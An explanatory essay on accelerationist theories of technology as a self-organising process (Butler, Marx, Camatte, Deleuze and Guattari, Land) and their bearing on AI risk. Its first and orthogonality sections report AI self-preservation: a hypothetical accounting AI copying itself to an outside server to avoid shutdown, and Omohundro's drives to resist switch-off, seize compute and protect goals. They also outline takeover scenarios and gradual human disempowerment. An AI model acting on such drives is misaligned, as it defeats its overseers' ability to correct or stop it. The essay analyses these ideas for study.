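# Accelerationist accounts of AI as a self-organising process, and what they imply for AI risk

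## What it means to call technology a self-organising process

Accelerationists think that capitalism and technology speed up each other's growth, and that humans should intensify this growth or cannot stop it. Some also think the growth is turning into artificial intelligence (AI). The British philosopher Nick Land gave that idea its best-known form in the 1990s, and later writers have reworked it as left-wing politics, as a physics of growth and as a warning. Their disagreements matter for AI risk because they concern what humans might lose control of.

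On the *agent view*, the main risk is that an individual AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. For example, a system built to run a company's accounts might copy itself to an outside server because a shutdown would interrupt the work. On the *process view*, the thing to explain or fear is the whole system of firms, states, people and machines. People could lose control of this larger system even if every AI system did exactly as its owner asked. Each firm in an industry might hand more decisions to its AI systems because rivals that did so were faster and cheaper. A manager who preferred to keep people in charge would eventually lose customers, so the managers together would end up with less say than any of them would have chosen.

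Real incidents now support the agent view. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures in a model trained for long tasks. The company's existing tests had missed these failures, and it paused internal access to the model while it built new tests. The agent view also dominates the academic literature. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) read 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, gathered in September 2024, and found much about AI as a rival to human minds and little about infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies.

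The best-known statement of the process view appeared after their search. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) predicts that decision-makers everywhere will face pressure to reduce human involvement, and that those who give in will displace those who resist. Critch had already told a similar story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), in which companies adopt management software until they trade mainly with one another and no longer need people. In a second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers, and in a third, banks automate instead of falling behind as they did earlier. All three versions end the same way. They are invented, so they are not evidence that anything like this will happen, but they illustrate the process view's claim that the outcome depends on competitive pressure and hardly at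 all on who does what first. Critch thought such an outcome could be explained both by its many agents and by the pressure on them, just as a body can be explained by both chemistry and biology. The remedies differ, though. One is to give each agent a strong preference against pushing humans aside, and the other is to reduce the pressure.

### Feedback and self-organisation

Feedback occurs when the result of a change acts back on its cause. A thermostat works by *negative feedback*, which counteracts change. When the room cools below 20 degrees, the heating comes on, and once the room has warmed, the heating goes off.

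A bank run works by *positive feedback*, in which a change causes more change in the same direction. A bank lends out most of what its customers deposit, so it cannot repay them all on one day. When a rumour leads some customers to withdraw their money, less cash remains for the others, who then have more reason to withdraw theirs. A bank that was sound before the rumour can fail this way, even though nobody in the queue wants it to and each person may be right to join.

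Calling feedback "positive" implies neither approval nor unlimited growth. If 100 withdrawals frighten 50 more customers into withdrawing, those 50 frighten another 25, and so on, the bank run stops at about 200 withdrawals. If every 100 withdrawals frighten 110 more customers into withdrawing, the run grows until the cash is gone. So two people can agree that AI helps its makers build better AI and still disagree about whether an explosion follows, because that depends on how much further improvement each improvement brings. Outside rules also affect the outcome, as deposit insurance does by removing most of the reason to withdraw.

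*Self-organisation* is order that arises from local interactions without a central designer. For example, an ant that finds food leaves a scent on its way home, and other ants tend to follow the strongest scent. Ants on the shorter route return sooner, so they mark it more often, and more ants follow. The scent on the longer route evaporates. The colony usually settles on the shorter route, although no ant has measured either one.

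Prices do something similar for people. If frost destroys part of the coffee harvest, the price rises, some drinkers cut back, and farmers elsewhere plant more, whether or not they have heard about the frost. Kulveit and colleagues also use coffee as an example, in which farmers, logistics workers and baristas, mostly acting in their own interest, supply a customer they will never meet. They add that this order serves people only as long as the customer has money, which she has mainly because other people will pay for her work.

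### Three senses of purpose

People naturally say that the colony "looks for" the shortest path or that the market "wants" cheaper labour. Such sentences explain behaviour by an end or purpose, which philosophers call *teleology*, and they can be based on three different facts.

Something can seem to have a purpose for different reasons. A mind may intend the end, as when an engineer pictures a bridge, picks the steps that lead to it, and changes them when the ground turns out to be soft. Selection may also have produced the fit between a thing and its end. Hearts pump blood well because animals with good hearts left more offspring, and surviving companies look thrifty partly because wasteful ones went bankrupt. In other cases, the purpose may be merely apparent. A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from wherever one drops it, with no plan and no history of selection. *The Superintelligent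 Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the everyday example of a driver who complains that the car didn't want to start.

Behaviour alone does not always distinguish these. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong informally proposed that an agent has goals if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. The marble passes that test, and so does Critch's example of a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them is distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Critch attributed this kind of robustness to control loops, such as competitive pressure, and advised against treating the process itself as an agent.

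In *AGI-08 Talk*, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2009) observed that markets and evolution both push agents towards rational behaviour, because rivals exploit mistakes, but that this pressure acts only on mistakes rivals are exploiting now. The most important difference is that a mind that inspects itself has foresight, so it can repair weaknesses no rival has found yet.

The sentence "capital wants to be rid of workers" may mean that firms which automate have been outcompeting firms which do not. That is a factual claim, and a tax on automation might make it false. Selection among firms could still get around the tax, but only if some firm happened to find a profitable way to do it. The sentence may also mean that something is planning to be rid of workers and would anticipate the tax. Evidence for the first reading is not evidence for the second, so a writer who moves from one to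 the other assumes a planner without evidence. A reader can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that nothing persistent is going on because there is no mind behind the process, but a bank run can sustain itself without anyone planning it.

### Autonomy, direction and goodness

Accelerationists and their critics often conflate three claims about technology and markets: that the process is autonomous, that it has a direction, and that the direction is good. Each can hold without the others. Nobody controls how English pronunciation changes, and it isn't changing in any particular direction. The Apollo programme had a definite direction but was not autonomous, because the American government could have cancelled it. Nobody queuing in a bank run controls it, and it leads towards the bank running out of cash, which is bad for nearly all of them.

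Calling technology autonomous can also mean either that no participant can stop the process alone (the weak reading) or that all of them together could not (the strong reading). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) has a headline that fits the weak reading, because in a prisoner's dilemma each party does better by continuing whatever the others do, although all would gain if all held back. Axios also quoted Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, then said that humans must coordinate to slow the race. His call for coordination makes sense only if the strong reading is false.

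The claim that the process is good needs a separate argument. The journalist Andy Beckett, in a 2017 summary reproduced in the blog essay *Nowhere Fast*, gave two possible reasons why accelerationists want technology and capitalism sped up: they think that this is best for humanity, or they think that humanity has no alternative. The first is a value judgement, and it assumes that human effort affects the speed. The second is a prediction, and if it is true without qualification, urging people to go faster is as pointless as urging them to stop. An accelerationist can answer that people affect the pace but not the destination, but must then still defend a faster pace. One can also accept that technology is largely autonomous and has a direction, yet think that the result is bad, as Kulveit and colleagues do when they warn of gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence as AI replaces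 people in many small steps.

### Orthogonality and the instrumental drives

The agent view rests on two further ideas about goals. The first, which Bostrom named the *orthogonality thesis*, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Such skill can serve any goal, so a brilliant machine's only final goal might be to calculate the decimals of pi.

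Bostrom can answer the objection that a very intelligent being would discover what is right and act on it. A strong enough standing desire might outweigh any moral belief, and a system might plan superbly without the faculty needed to grasp moral facts. He could also cite David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, but his argument does not depend on it.

Armstrong conceded that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, since an agent that wants to be stupid will not stay clever for long. He defended a narrower version, which leaves out goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use. He argued that anyone who denies this version would have to name a goal that no efficient system could be built to pursue, even by a highly motivated society with a million years and huge resources. This is a strong argument about which minds can exist,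 but Armstrong set aside how goals and intelligence change together over time. That leaves room for Land's objection that intelligence makes its own goals.

The second idea is that very different goals call for similar sub-goals. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called these sub-goals "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His talk on the paper used the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to resist. More computing power would improve its play, so it has a reason to acquire some, and no reason to care if others lose out. If someone changed its goal, its future self would neglect chess, so it has a reason to protect the goal. The robot would have these reasons even if it felt no fear or greed. Bostrom, who restated the idea as the *instrumental convergence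 thesis*, disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People have no drive to file tax returns, for example, even though doing so helps with many of their goals.

Together, the two ideas form the standard argument that humans could lose control of AI. A superintelligent system need not share human values. Whatever it values, it will probably have reason to gather resources and remove threats to itself. Humans are possible threats, and they are made of and live on resources it could use. The system may stop cooperating with them once cooperation no longer serves its goals.

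The argument has a gap because orthogonality concerns only what is possible, not what engineers will build. Bostrom partly filled it by remarking that a simple goal, such as calculating pi, is probably easier to build in than a human one. Armstrong used orthogonality only to warn designers that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Bostrom's case for unlimited acquisition also assumed a *singleton*, a single decision-maker with no serious rival. He wrote that strategic considerations among rivals complicate the picture in ways nobody fully understands.

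Purpose in this argument means intention, which requires a machine to represent a goal and plan for it. A market does not obviously do that. Anyone who ascribes drives to capitalism therefore has to show either that it plans or that selection can give it drives without planning.

### The strands and their dates

The ideas are older than the name.

- 1990s: Land and the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group that formed at the University of Warwick, celebrated capitalism as a runaway process. As Williams (2013), in *Escape Velocities*, summarised him, Land believed that capitalist speed alone could bring about a technological singularity, with humans discarded along the way as drag.
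- About 2010: the critic Benjamin Noys coined "accelerationism" as a label for a position he opposed. He applied it to French texts of the 1970s whose authors, on his reading, wanted to radicalise capitalism until it broke.
- 2013: Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published their "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics" and so launched the left strand, which hopes to turn capitalist technology to post-capitalist ends.
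- 2022: effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online as a defence of fast AI development, partly by appeal to thermodynamics. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, places it on the right and notes its debts to Land.

Violent far-right extremists use the same word for a different doctrine, that attacks should sharpen social conflict until the existing order gives way.

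## Marx, Butler, and Deleuze and Guattari on machinery that drives itself

Accelerationists took their picture of technology from a few older texts that contain little about computers. The English novelist Samuel Butler described machines as a new form of life that evolves. Karl Marx described factory machinery that rules the workers who tend it, and French writers of the 1970s extended his account to all of society. They all thought that people were losing control, but they disagreed about what people were losing control of and whether anyone could regain it.

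### Butler: machines that evolve through their users

Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when he read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on the history of ideas about self-replicating machines, he first wrote an anonymous dialogue for the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*, in which one speaker supported Darwin's theory and the other opposed it. In June 1863 the same paper printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius".

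The letter traces all machinery back to the lever, as a naturalist might trace animals to a common ancestor. Some machines still have useless parts left over from earlier designs. Watches descend from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and if everyone came to use a watch, clocks would die out as the great reptiles did. Butler proposed that machines evolve through a process like natural selection, in which people copy the designs that are useful to them and drop the rest.

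Butler had to answer the obvious objection that machines do not reproduce. In the letter he joked about a "fertile union between two steam engines" and admitted that machines depend on people for their offspring. He gave a better answer in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that has banned most machinery. The case for the ban is set out in a philosopher's "Book of the Machines", which compares machines to red clover. Clover cannot set seed unless a bumblebee carries its pollen, yet nobody says that it has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, and people could be part of the reproductive system of machines in the same way.

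The analogy shows that a lineage can evolve even if another species reproduces it. Evolution requires copying, variation, and some difference in which variants get copied, and machines have all of these. But it does not show that the lineage will escape the control of the species that copies it. Bees choose flowers for their nectar without knowing how clover is changing, whereas people who buy steam engines can think about how the engines are developing and pass laws about them. They are more like dog breeders than bees, and breeding has mostly made dogs more obedient.

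Butler nevertheless expected the machines that served people to end up ruling them. Each machine is useful to whoever buys it, but more and more people spend their lives tending machines, though nobody chooses this overall result. He thought people would become the machines' domestic animals, probably better off than before, because the machines would need them and so treat them kindly. Then, without explaining why people should resist such a comfortable future, he called for the destruction of every machine. If this was impossible, he added, that proved people were already slaves. This does not follow, because people could not give up wheat tomorrow without a famine, yet wheat does not govern them. But his point does show that dependence on machines can remove the option of giving them up long before any machine has a will of its own.

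The philosopher in *Erewhon* also argues that machines may one day be conscious. If plants that trap flies and potatoes that grow towards the light have some consciousness, advanced machines may have its beginnings too. If they have none, then humans descend from things that were not conscious, and conscious machines could do the same. The argument about selection does not require machines to be conscious, since clover evolves without consciousness. The philosopher fears the speed at which machines are changing rather than any existing machine, and he wants people to check that change while they still can. The Erewhonians take his advice, so people stop the process in the novel, unlike in the letter.

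Butler did not settle on one view of machines. In the preface to the novel, he mentions a second newspaper article that treated them "from a different point of view". He also used that view in the book, where a rival philosopher regards machines as extra limbs. On that account, people evolve by gaining better tools, so there is no separate race of machines to fear.

### Marx: from the hand tool to the automatic factory

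Butler wrote about usefulness to "man", which leaves open who chooses the machines. Marx thought factory owners choose them, for profit. He filled the notebooks called the *Grundrisse* in 1857–58 and never published them. In some pages that later readers named the *Fragment on Machines*, he argued that capital employs machinery only so far as it gets workers to spend more of their time working for capital. By this test, a machine that only made work lighter would not be worth buying. Marx often wrote of capital as though it acted, but most of these sentences can be read as describing what owners do under competition.

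Marx's account begins with the hand tool, which the worker moves and whose results depend on the worker's skill. Employers then divide the work into smaller operations, which become so repetitive that a mechanism can take them over. Marx thought most machinery had arisen this way. Owners apply science directly to production only in advanced industry, where invention itself becomes a business.

In Marx's account, the last stage is an automatic system driven by a power source that keeps itself in motion. A handloom weaver sets the pace of the work, but a mill worker minding power looms follows the machine's pace, feeding it and watching for stoppages. The skill now belongs to the machine, which Marx said had "a soul of its own", although this soul consisted only of the mechanical laws its builders had put to use.

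The employer's equipment also incorporates what weavers knew about weaving and what scientists have learned about mechanics and chemistry. The mill worker does not have to understand any of this knowledge and experiences it as an outside power. Marx wrote that capital absorbs the productive forces "of the social brain" and gets the progress of science free of charge.

He also called this shared knowledge the "general intellect", using the English words in a German text. Pasquinelli (2019) connects the phrase with the March of Intellect, a British campaign for mass education, which The London Magazine supported in 1828 for the good of the "general intellect of the country". This history suggests a more ordinary meaning than a collective mind growing inside the machinery. *Marx against Marx*, a critical reading of the Fragment, adds that the concept appears nowhere else in Marx's work. It treats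 the Fragment as mainly about fixed capital, the machines, buildings and other things that last through many rounds of production.

Marx predicted that this development would undermine wage labour. His reasoning depends on his theory that only labour creates new value, and that profit comes from surplus labour, the hours people work beyond those that cover their wages. Suppose ten workers each work twelve hours a day, and six of each worker's hours cover their wages. Their employer gets sixty hours of surplus labour a day. If a machine lets one worker do the work of all ten, the employer gets at most twelve, even if that worker's wages fall to nothing. Each owner still has reason to buy the machine, because it lets him undercut his rivals. So owners keep reducing the labour on which their profits as a class depend. Marx called capital "the moving contradiction" for this reason.

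Marx expected that as science and machinery came to produce most wealth, hours of work would become a poor measure of it, and production for exchange would break down. The workers would have to take possession of their own surplus labour. Society could then use the machines to shorten everyone's working day, and would measure its wealth in free time. Nothing in the machines themselves prevents this, since they work the same way whoever owns them.

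More than 160 years of automation have not ended wage labour. Part of the explanation is in the Fragment itself, where Marx wrote that capital always tends to turn the time it frees into more surplus labour. When it frees too much, goods go unsold and work stops for a while, which describes a slump better than the end of an economic system. Marques (2022), in *Intelecto geral*, treats the prediction that automation would end capitalism as a misconception that Marx later overcame. Most economists today also reject the theory of value behind it. But Marx's account of the steps from hand tool to automatic factory does not depend on that theory, so a reader can accept the account without the prediction, as Land later did.

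### Camatte: capital without capitalists

Jacques Camatte had given up on Marx's exit twenty years before Land. According to the International Communist Current, a left-communist organisation that criticises him, he began as a follower of the Italian communist Amadeo Bordiga and eventually abandoned Marxism and the theory of class struggle. In *The Wandering of Humanity*, Camatte (1973) argued that capital "has run away (as the cyberneticians put it)". Cybernetics is the study of feedback and control, and a runaway is unchecked positive feedback.

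He argued that once nearly everyone works for wages, the old classes dissolve and individual capitalists no longer direct anything. Only a struggle between organisations, which he called gangs, remains. In his account, any organisation that sets out to oppose capital becomes part of it. A union that wins higher wages, for instance, also supplies firms with better customers.

Camatte saw three possible courses apart from the destruction of humanity, which he thought nobody could rule out. People might become accessories of an automated system while still carrying out its tasks. The human species might change into a perfectly programmable being, which would make the automated system unnecessary. Or capital might give people whatever they want without ever satisfying them. He expected the three to develop together and thought human evolution would stop in each case.

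This is the strong reading of autonomy, on which all the participants acting together could not stop the process. Camatte weakened it by admitting that capital still depends on human activity and creativity, which people could presumably withhold. He also claimed that natural limits do not stop capital, because it adapts to them, "by anti-pollution, for example". But legislators passed laws against pollution, often over the objections of firms. If laws that restrain firms count as capital adapting, it is hard to think of anything people could do that would count as controlling it.

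Camatte thought the process had escaped human control, so he also dismissed the socialist hope of directing industrial development towards other ends. He called it an illusion that had collapsed between 1913 and 1945. The left accelerationists of 2013 took up much the same hope. A passage from Camatte's journal, quoted in the introduction to the English edition, concluded from the French protests of May 1968 that people needed a new way of living.

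### Deleuze and Guattari: breaking limits and rebuilding them

The philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari gave accelerationism its central phrase in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972). They described societies by how they handle *flows* of money, goods, workers and desire. In older societies, custom or a ruler "coded" these flows by fixing who could farm which land and what people could exchange for what.

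*Deterritorialisation* is the loosening of people, things or practices from the land, customs or institutions that held them in place. When English landowners fenced off the commons, villagers lost their customary right to graze animals, and many had to look for paid work elsewhere. Meanwhile, merchants and bankers were building up wealth in money, which was not tied to land. Following Marx, Deleuze and Guattari dated capitalism from the meeting of these two flows, when money could buy the labour of workers who had nothing else to sell.

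They insisted that the meeting might never have happened. Rome had private property, great fortunes, trade and dispossessed producers, but developed an economy based on slavery. China in the thirteenth century seemed to have the technical conditions for capitalism, but the state closed mines once it had enough metal and kept merchants under close control. On this account, capitalism arose by chance, and a state had once held it back. That makes the book harder to use as evidence that capitalism was always moving toward a particular end.

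*Reterritorialisation* is the opposite movement, in which institutions bring what has been freed back under control, often in a form that looks old. Fascist governments ran modern industries while promising to restore the nation and its soil. Deleuze and Guattari called the fascist state capitalism's "most fantastic attempt" at reterritorialisation.

In the famous passage, Deleuze and Guattari asked where a revolutionary path might lie. One possibility was for poor countries to withdraw from the world market, as the economist Samir Amin advised, but they compared this to fascist economics. They then asked whether the answer might be to go further in the direction of the market, because the flows were perhaps not yet deterritorialised enough. They wrote that one should "accelerate the process", a phrase they credited to Nietzsche, and added that "we haven't seen anything yet".

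Deleuze and Guattari worded this tentatively, with two questions and a "perhaps" before the conclusion. The process they had in mind was what they called schizophrenia, in which flows run entirely free, though readers often take the passage as advice to speed up capitalism. They thought that the patient in a psychiatric ward is what remains after society has stopped this process in someone. A few pages later they warned that it would be "a serious error" to treat capitalist and schizophrenic flows as the same. Capitalism also tends to set flows loose, but it can only function by holding that tendency back.

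Their explanation for this comes from Marx's *Capital*. Capitalism develops production for its own sake and breaks every custom or border in the way. Yet it does so only to increase capital that somebody already owns, so whatever it frees has to be turned back into property and profit. Digital copying, for example, later meant that songs no longer depended on discs and shops, but a song that anyone can copy for free earns no money, so record companies used copyright law and subscription services to tie songs to owners again. This replaced the old limit with a new one over a much wider area.

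Capitalism replaces the old codes with what Deleuze and Guattari called an *axiomatic*, a set of rules about quantities such as prices and wages that apply whatever is being bought or sold. It can absorb opposition by adding a rule, such as one for unions when workers demand recognition for them. Deleuze and Guattari joked that there could even be a rule for the language of dolphins. Because capitalism keeps moving its limits in this way, they did not expect it to reach a final one and collapse, as the Fragment suggests it will.

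The state is part of this arrangement. Finance can cross borders, for instance, while central banks manage the money people earn and spend. Deleuze and Guattari remarked that capital might fly off to the moon if the state did not bring it back to earth. If they are right, capital that escaped every restraint would cease to be capital, a point Mark Fisher later used against Land. But the theory is hard to test because, as Deleuze and Guattari conceded, loosening and tying down may be almost impossible to tell apart, so a new regulation or a new market could count as either.

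### Evolution, a social relation or a flow

These writers meant different things by autonomy. Suppose engineers build a factory that copies itself and needs no workers. Butler would see machines that had acquired reproductive organs. For him, the machines' line of descent, which has so far evolved through human choices, becomes autonomous. People would keep some control over it as long as they decided which versions of the factory got built, but they would lose that control if the factories that copied themselves fastest replaced the others.

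Marx would look at who owned the factory. He wrote that machinery makes workers dependent only as fixed capital, and that it is fixed capital only because they work for wages. The machine's apparent power is therefore a relation between people, which they could change by taking the factory into common ownership. The factory would make that harder in one respect, because workers it did not need could no longer stop it by striking. Camatte remarked that workers might at least be a passive barrier to capital, and this factory would remove that barrier. Camatte would also expect a new owner, public or private, to run the factory much as the last one did.

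In *Anti-Oedipus*, Deleuze and Guattari argue that people are slaves of the "social machine", never of technical machines, and that the factory's owner serves the social machine too. For them, it is the circulation of money, goods and labour that has a motion of its own. A factory without workers would still need a currency, courts that enforce property rights, and customers with incomes. Governments maintain the currency and the courts, and could use them to interrupt the circulation. Deleuze and Guattari doubted that governments would do so, because the modern state took shape within that circulation and its main work is to regulate it.

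## Nick Land's claim that capitalism is an artificial intelligence

Deleuze and Guattari thought that capitalism sets money, goods and people loose and then has to tie them down again. Nick Land agreed that it sets them loose, but expected its attempts to tie them down to fail. In essays he wrote while teaching at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, he argued that capitalism would keep loosening these ties until it no longer needed people, and that it was turning into an artificial intelligence as it did so. *Akseleracijos ekstazė* (Tuomas, 2022) cites a 2017 interview in which Land still held this view, saying that capitalism and AI are the same process.

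Land's *Fanged Noumena* (2011), a collection of his early writings, dates "Circuitries" to 1992 and "Machinic Desire" to 1993. He gave "Meltdown" as a talk at Warwick in May 1994 but first printed it in 1997, so some writers date it differently. "Cyberpositive", which he wrote with the cultural theorist Sadie Plant, is usually dated 1994. The abstract of its Greek translation, Plant and Land's *Κυβερνοθετική* (2021), describes it as a montage that fuses science fiction with philosophy. Most of these essays fit that description, and it is often hard to tell whether a sentence makes a claim or sets a scene. Land's later "Teleoplexy", printed in Mackay and Avanessian's anthology *#Accelerate* (2014), and his *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (May 2017) are easier to follow.

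Land never set the theory out as an argument. Together, though, these texts supply one:

1. Positive feedback does not always burn itself out. Some runaway processes rebuild themselves as they grow, and so keep going.
2. Capitalism is a process of this kind. Trade pays for machinery, and machinery produces more to trade.
3. Markets solve problems that no participant could solve alone, so they are already a form of intelligence.
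4. Competition moves this intelligence out of people and into machines, because wages are a cost.
5. The process favours whatever makes it grow. It has no other purpose, and human purposes matter to it only while they help.
6. AI is therefore what capitalism becomes, rather than one of the products it happens to sell.
7. Governments and other institutions can slow the process, but it speeds up faster than they can react.

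Many of Land's opponents could accept the first two premises. The third is where the trouble starts.

### The quarrel with Wiener

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics in the 1940s. Engineers in his tradition valued negative feedback because it keeps a machine steady, and they treated runaway positive feedback as a fault. In "Circuitries", Land quotes one of Wiener's successors, who wrote that unchecked positive feedback leads to "the destruction of the system itself". For example, when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, the howl gets louder until the amplifier reaches its limit, without producing anything new.

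Land thought this left out the interesting case. He distinguished three kinds of circuit. Stabilising circuits suppress change, and short-range runaway circuits, like the howling microphone, produce a burst of change and then stop. In long-range runaway circuits, he wrote, "the self is perpetuated as something redesigned". His own examples, such as Nietzsche's will to power, are abstract. Machine tools show the idea better. An early lathe could cut parts for a more precise lathe, which could cut parts for a still more precise one, and the later lathes could make things the first could not. Land accused Wiener's followers of treating all runaway processes as short-range ones.

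In "Machinic Desire" he took an example from the origin of life. Natural selection seems to need something like DNA to work on, yet DNA seems too complex to have arisen without natural selection. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith proposed that clay crystals evolved first, by copying their own structure with variations, that some came to build parts of DNA, and that the new molecules eventually copied themselves without the clay. Land also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought that a comparable change was under way between living things and machines. This goes further than Butler's comparison with clover, because clover still needs the bee, while DNA no longer needs the clay in Cairns-Smith's account. Cairns-Smith's hypothesis is speculative, and at best it shows that such a takeover could happen.

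Land was right that some runaway processes build things, but he gave no way of telling in advance which ones will. A speculative bubble can look much like an industrial revolution in its first few years. He also underrated how much growth depends on damping. A chip factory has to hold temperature, dust and voltage within very narrow limits, so even the fastest-growing industry relies on thousands of devices that work like thermostats.

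Land also disagreed with his French sources, Deleuze and Guattari, about whether capitalism's rules amount to a cybernetic machine. They had denied it, and he dismissed the denial as "preposterous humanism". Tuomas objects that Land read them selectively, concentrating on deterritorialisation and dismissing their later book's warnings that it can go badly. Calling capitalism a feedback circuit also doesn't answer their point that whatever capitalism frees has to become somebody's property again.

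### Why markets count as intelligent

In "Machinic Desire", Land called markets the "immanent intelligence" of the economy, meaning that the intelligence lies in the economy's ordinary workings instead of in a planner above them. As in the earlier coffee example, prices combine what many buyers and sellers separately know, and losses weed out plans that do not work. Land compared taking markets out of an economy to removing part of a brain. He held that things are exactly what they do, so he saw no need to look for understanding behind a market's performance and would not have been troubled by a critic's objection that it has none.

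Land's account of how this intelligence moves into machines starts with labour costs. He argued in *Meltdown* that once a firm records human activity as a cost, technology becomes a substitute for it. Machines first replaced muscle, then increasingly took over coordinating the work. In "Circuitries" he argued that machines replace the functions of the brain's cortex last, so people can easily mistake this delay for a permanent privilege. He predicted that AI would overtake biological intelligence within "a few decades".

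In "Meltdown", Land also drew on economists who studied increasing returns, where success makes further success easier. A program that many firms use attracts more developers, whose additions attract more firms. If the program helps design computer chips, the chips get cheaper, the program runs faster, and its owners have more money to improve it. Land treated the trading, investment and computing as one circuit, so he saw no boundary between capitalism and AI.

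But the argument uses "intelligence" both for the way a market adjusts millions of plans to one another and for an AI system's ability to predict, plan and solve problems that someone gives it. A market can pay for the second kind of intelligence without having it. The difference would shrink if AI systems set most prices, chose most investments and designed their own successors, because AI would then carry out the market's calculations. Land's claim is more plausible as a forecast of that situation than as a description of the economy in 1993.

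It also seems possible to have AI without capitalism. Governments paid for much of the early research on computers, and a socialist state might have continued it. Land's 2017 text rules this out by definition, because anything that can consistently feed the acceleration ["will necessarily, or by essence, be capital"]. A Soviet planning ministry that built a superintelligence would therefore count as capital. This makes Land's claim true by definition, but it can't then be used to predict whether public ownership would change the outcome, which the left accelerationists wanted to know.

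One of Land's predictions about AI itself has held up. In 1994 AI still had two main approaches: expert systems, for which programmers wrote the rules, and "connectionist" networks, which learned from examples. Land backed the networks. He thought their behaviour would be impossible to theorise or predict, so that "no one knows what to expect". Networks became the dominant approach, and their developers still cannot fully predict what they will do. This counts in favour of his judgement of AI, but it doesn't bear on whether capitalism is an AI.

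### An intelligence from the future

In "Machinic Desire", Land wrote that what people see as the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent ...". In his account, the invader must build itself from its enemy's resources, meaning human labour, money and institutions.

On a weak reading, this describes how investment works. Land's *Teleoplexy* begins with the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who held that capital makes production more roundabout. People who catch fish by hand can eat less for a week and use the time to make a net. They do this because of fish they expect to catch later, which may not have hatched yet. AI investment has the same structure on a much larger scale, since builders are using land, steel and electricity now for systems that do not exist yet. Vincent Lê's *The no-human future* (2026) mentions the Stargate Project, a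 venture of OpenAI and several partners that aims to spend up to 500 billion dollars by 2029.

Several passages support this reading. Land wrote in "Machinic Desire" that money introduces the future "as an abstract magnitude", which fits the way a share price depends on profits expected ten years from now. In "Meltdown" he wrote that armies fight future wars in simulation, and that these wars are real even if they never happen outside a computer. This could mean that the simulations shape what armies buy and train for. In each case the cause is an expectation, which exists in the present and may be wrong.

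On a strong reading, which Land's wording often suggests, the future itself acts on the past. "Circuitries" describes an infection by the future and an inverted causality, and in "Meltdown" Land insisted that the matter was not one of "hope, aspiration or prophecy", which seems to exclude the weak reading. The best philosophical support for the strong reading comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that time is a form the human mind gives to experience and not a feature of things in themselves. Tuomas shows that Land placed capital outside human experience in Kant's sense. If capital does belong there, perhaps it is not bound by the order of before and after. But Kant thought the same about cause and effect, so anyone who uses his argument to place capital outside time can no longer justify saying that capital causes anything.

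The two readings have different implications for mistaken expectations. If the influence comes from people's expectations of the future, false expectations should steer people as well as true ones, and they often do, as when investors put money into railways that failed. Only events that really happen should have an influence if it comes from the actual future.

"Meltdown" contains something close to a test, a list of the thresholds through which Land said modern culture was accelerating: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The first gap is 256 years, and each later gap is half as long as the one before. If the halving continued for ever, the gaps would add up to 512 years, so infinitely many thresholds would fall before 2012 and the process would reach infinite speed on a definite date. (Land called the pattern a logistic curve, but a logistic curve levels off.)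 *Fanged Noumena*'s editors give 2012 as the year when Land's circuit reaches infinite density. No meltdown happened that year. Read as an anticipation, the list is a failed forecast, and it is hard to explain as a message from the future unless one treats the dates as part of the fiction.

The weak reading therefore explains everything that needs explaining, including the failures. But it doesn't support Land's claim that this future is inevitable, because people can expect a future that never arrives.

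### Hyperstition

The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, which Land and Plant set up at Warwick, used the word *hyperstition* for an idea, often a fiction, that helps make itself true by changing what people do. The word appears in the title of a collection the group published in 1999.

Bitcoin is a good financial example. When it began in 2009, nobody would have given anything for a bitcoin, and the idea that it was money was close to a fiction. Some people believed it or thought that others would, so they bought bitcoins and the price rose. The network pays the owners of its computers in bitcoins, so a higher price attracted more computers, which made the shared record of payments harder to falsify. That gave people a better reason to believe in the currency. 421's *Nick Land* quotes a passage from Land's book *Crypto-Current* that describes this loop without using the word hyperstition.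 Land writes there that exploiting Bitcoin's economic opportunities "automatically reinforces its technical operation".

The bank run in the first section also made a belief true, but it required only belief, while Bitcoin needed working software as well. Many other digital currencies had equally good stories and failed. Belief can change a price directly, but it changes the physical world only by leading people to pay for work, which may fail. The American company Theranos raised hundreds of millions of dollars for a machine that was supposed to run many tests on a few drops of blood, but the machine never did what its founder had promised.

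Belief in superintelligence can likewise raise money for chips and researchers. Investors can infer even from a warning that superintelligence would be dangerous that someone thinks it is possible. But belief does not determine whether enough money will produce it, which is a technical question.

### How means become ends

*Teleoplexy* is Land's word for the purposiveness of a system that intensifies itself and turns means into ends. The fishing net example also shows how means could become ends. People first make nets because they want fish. Suppose that some families eat most of their catch, while others sell it to pay for more nets, and later for machines that make nets. After a few generations, the second group owns most of the nets and machines. To an observer, the village's main business would be expanding its equipment, although nobody had decided that equipment mattered more than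 food.

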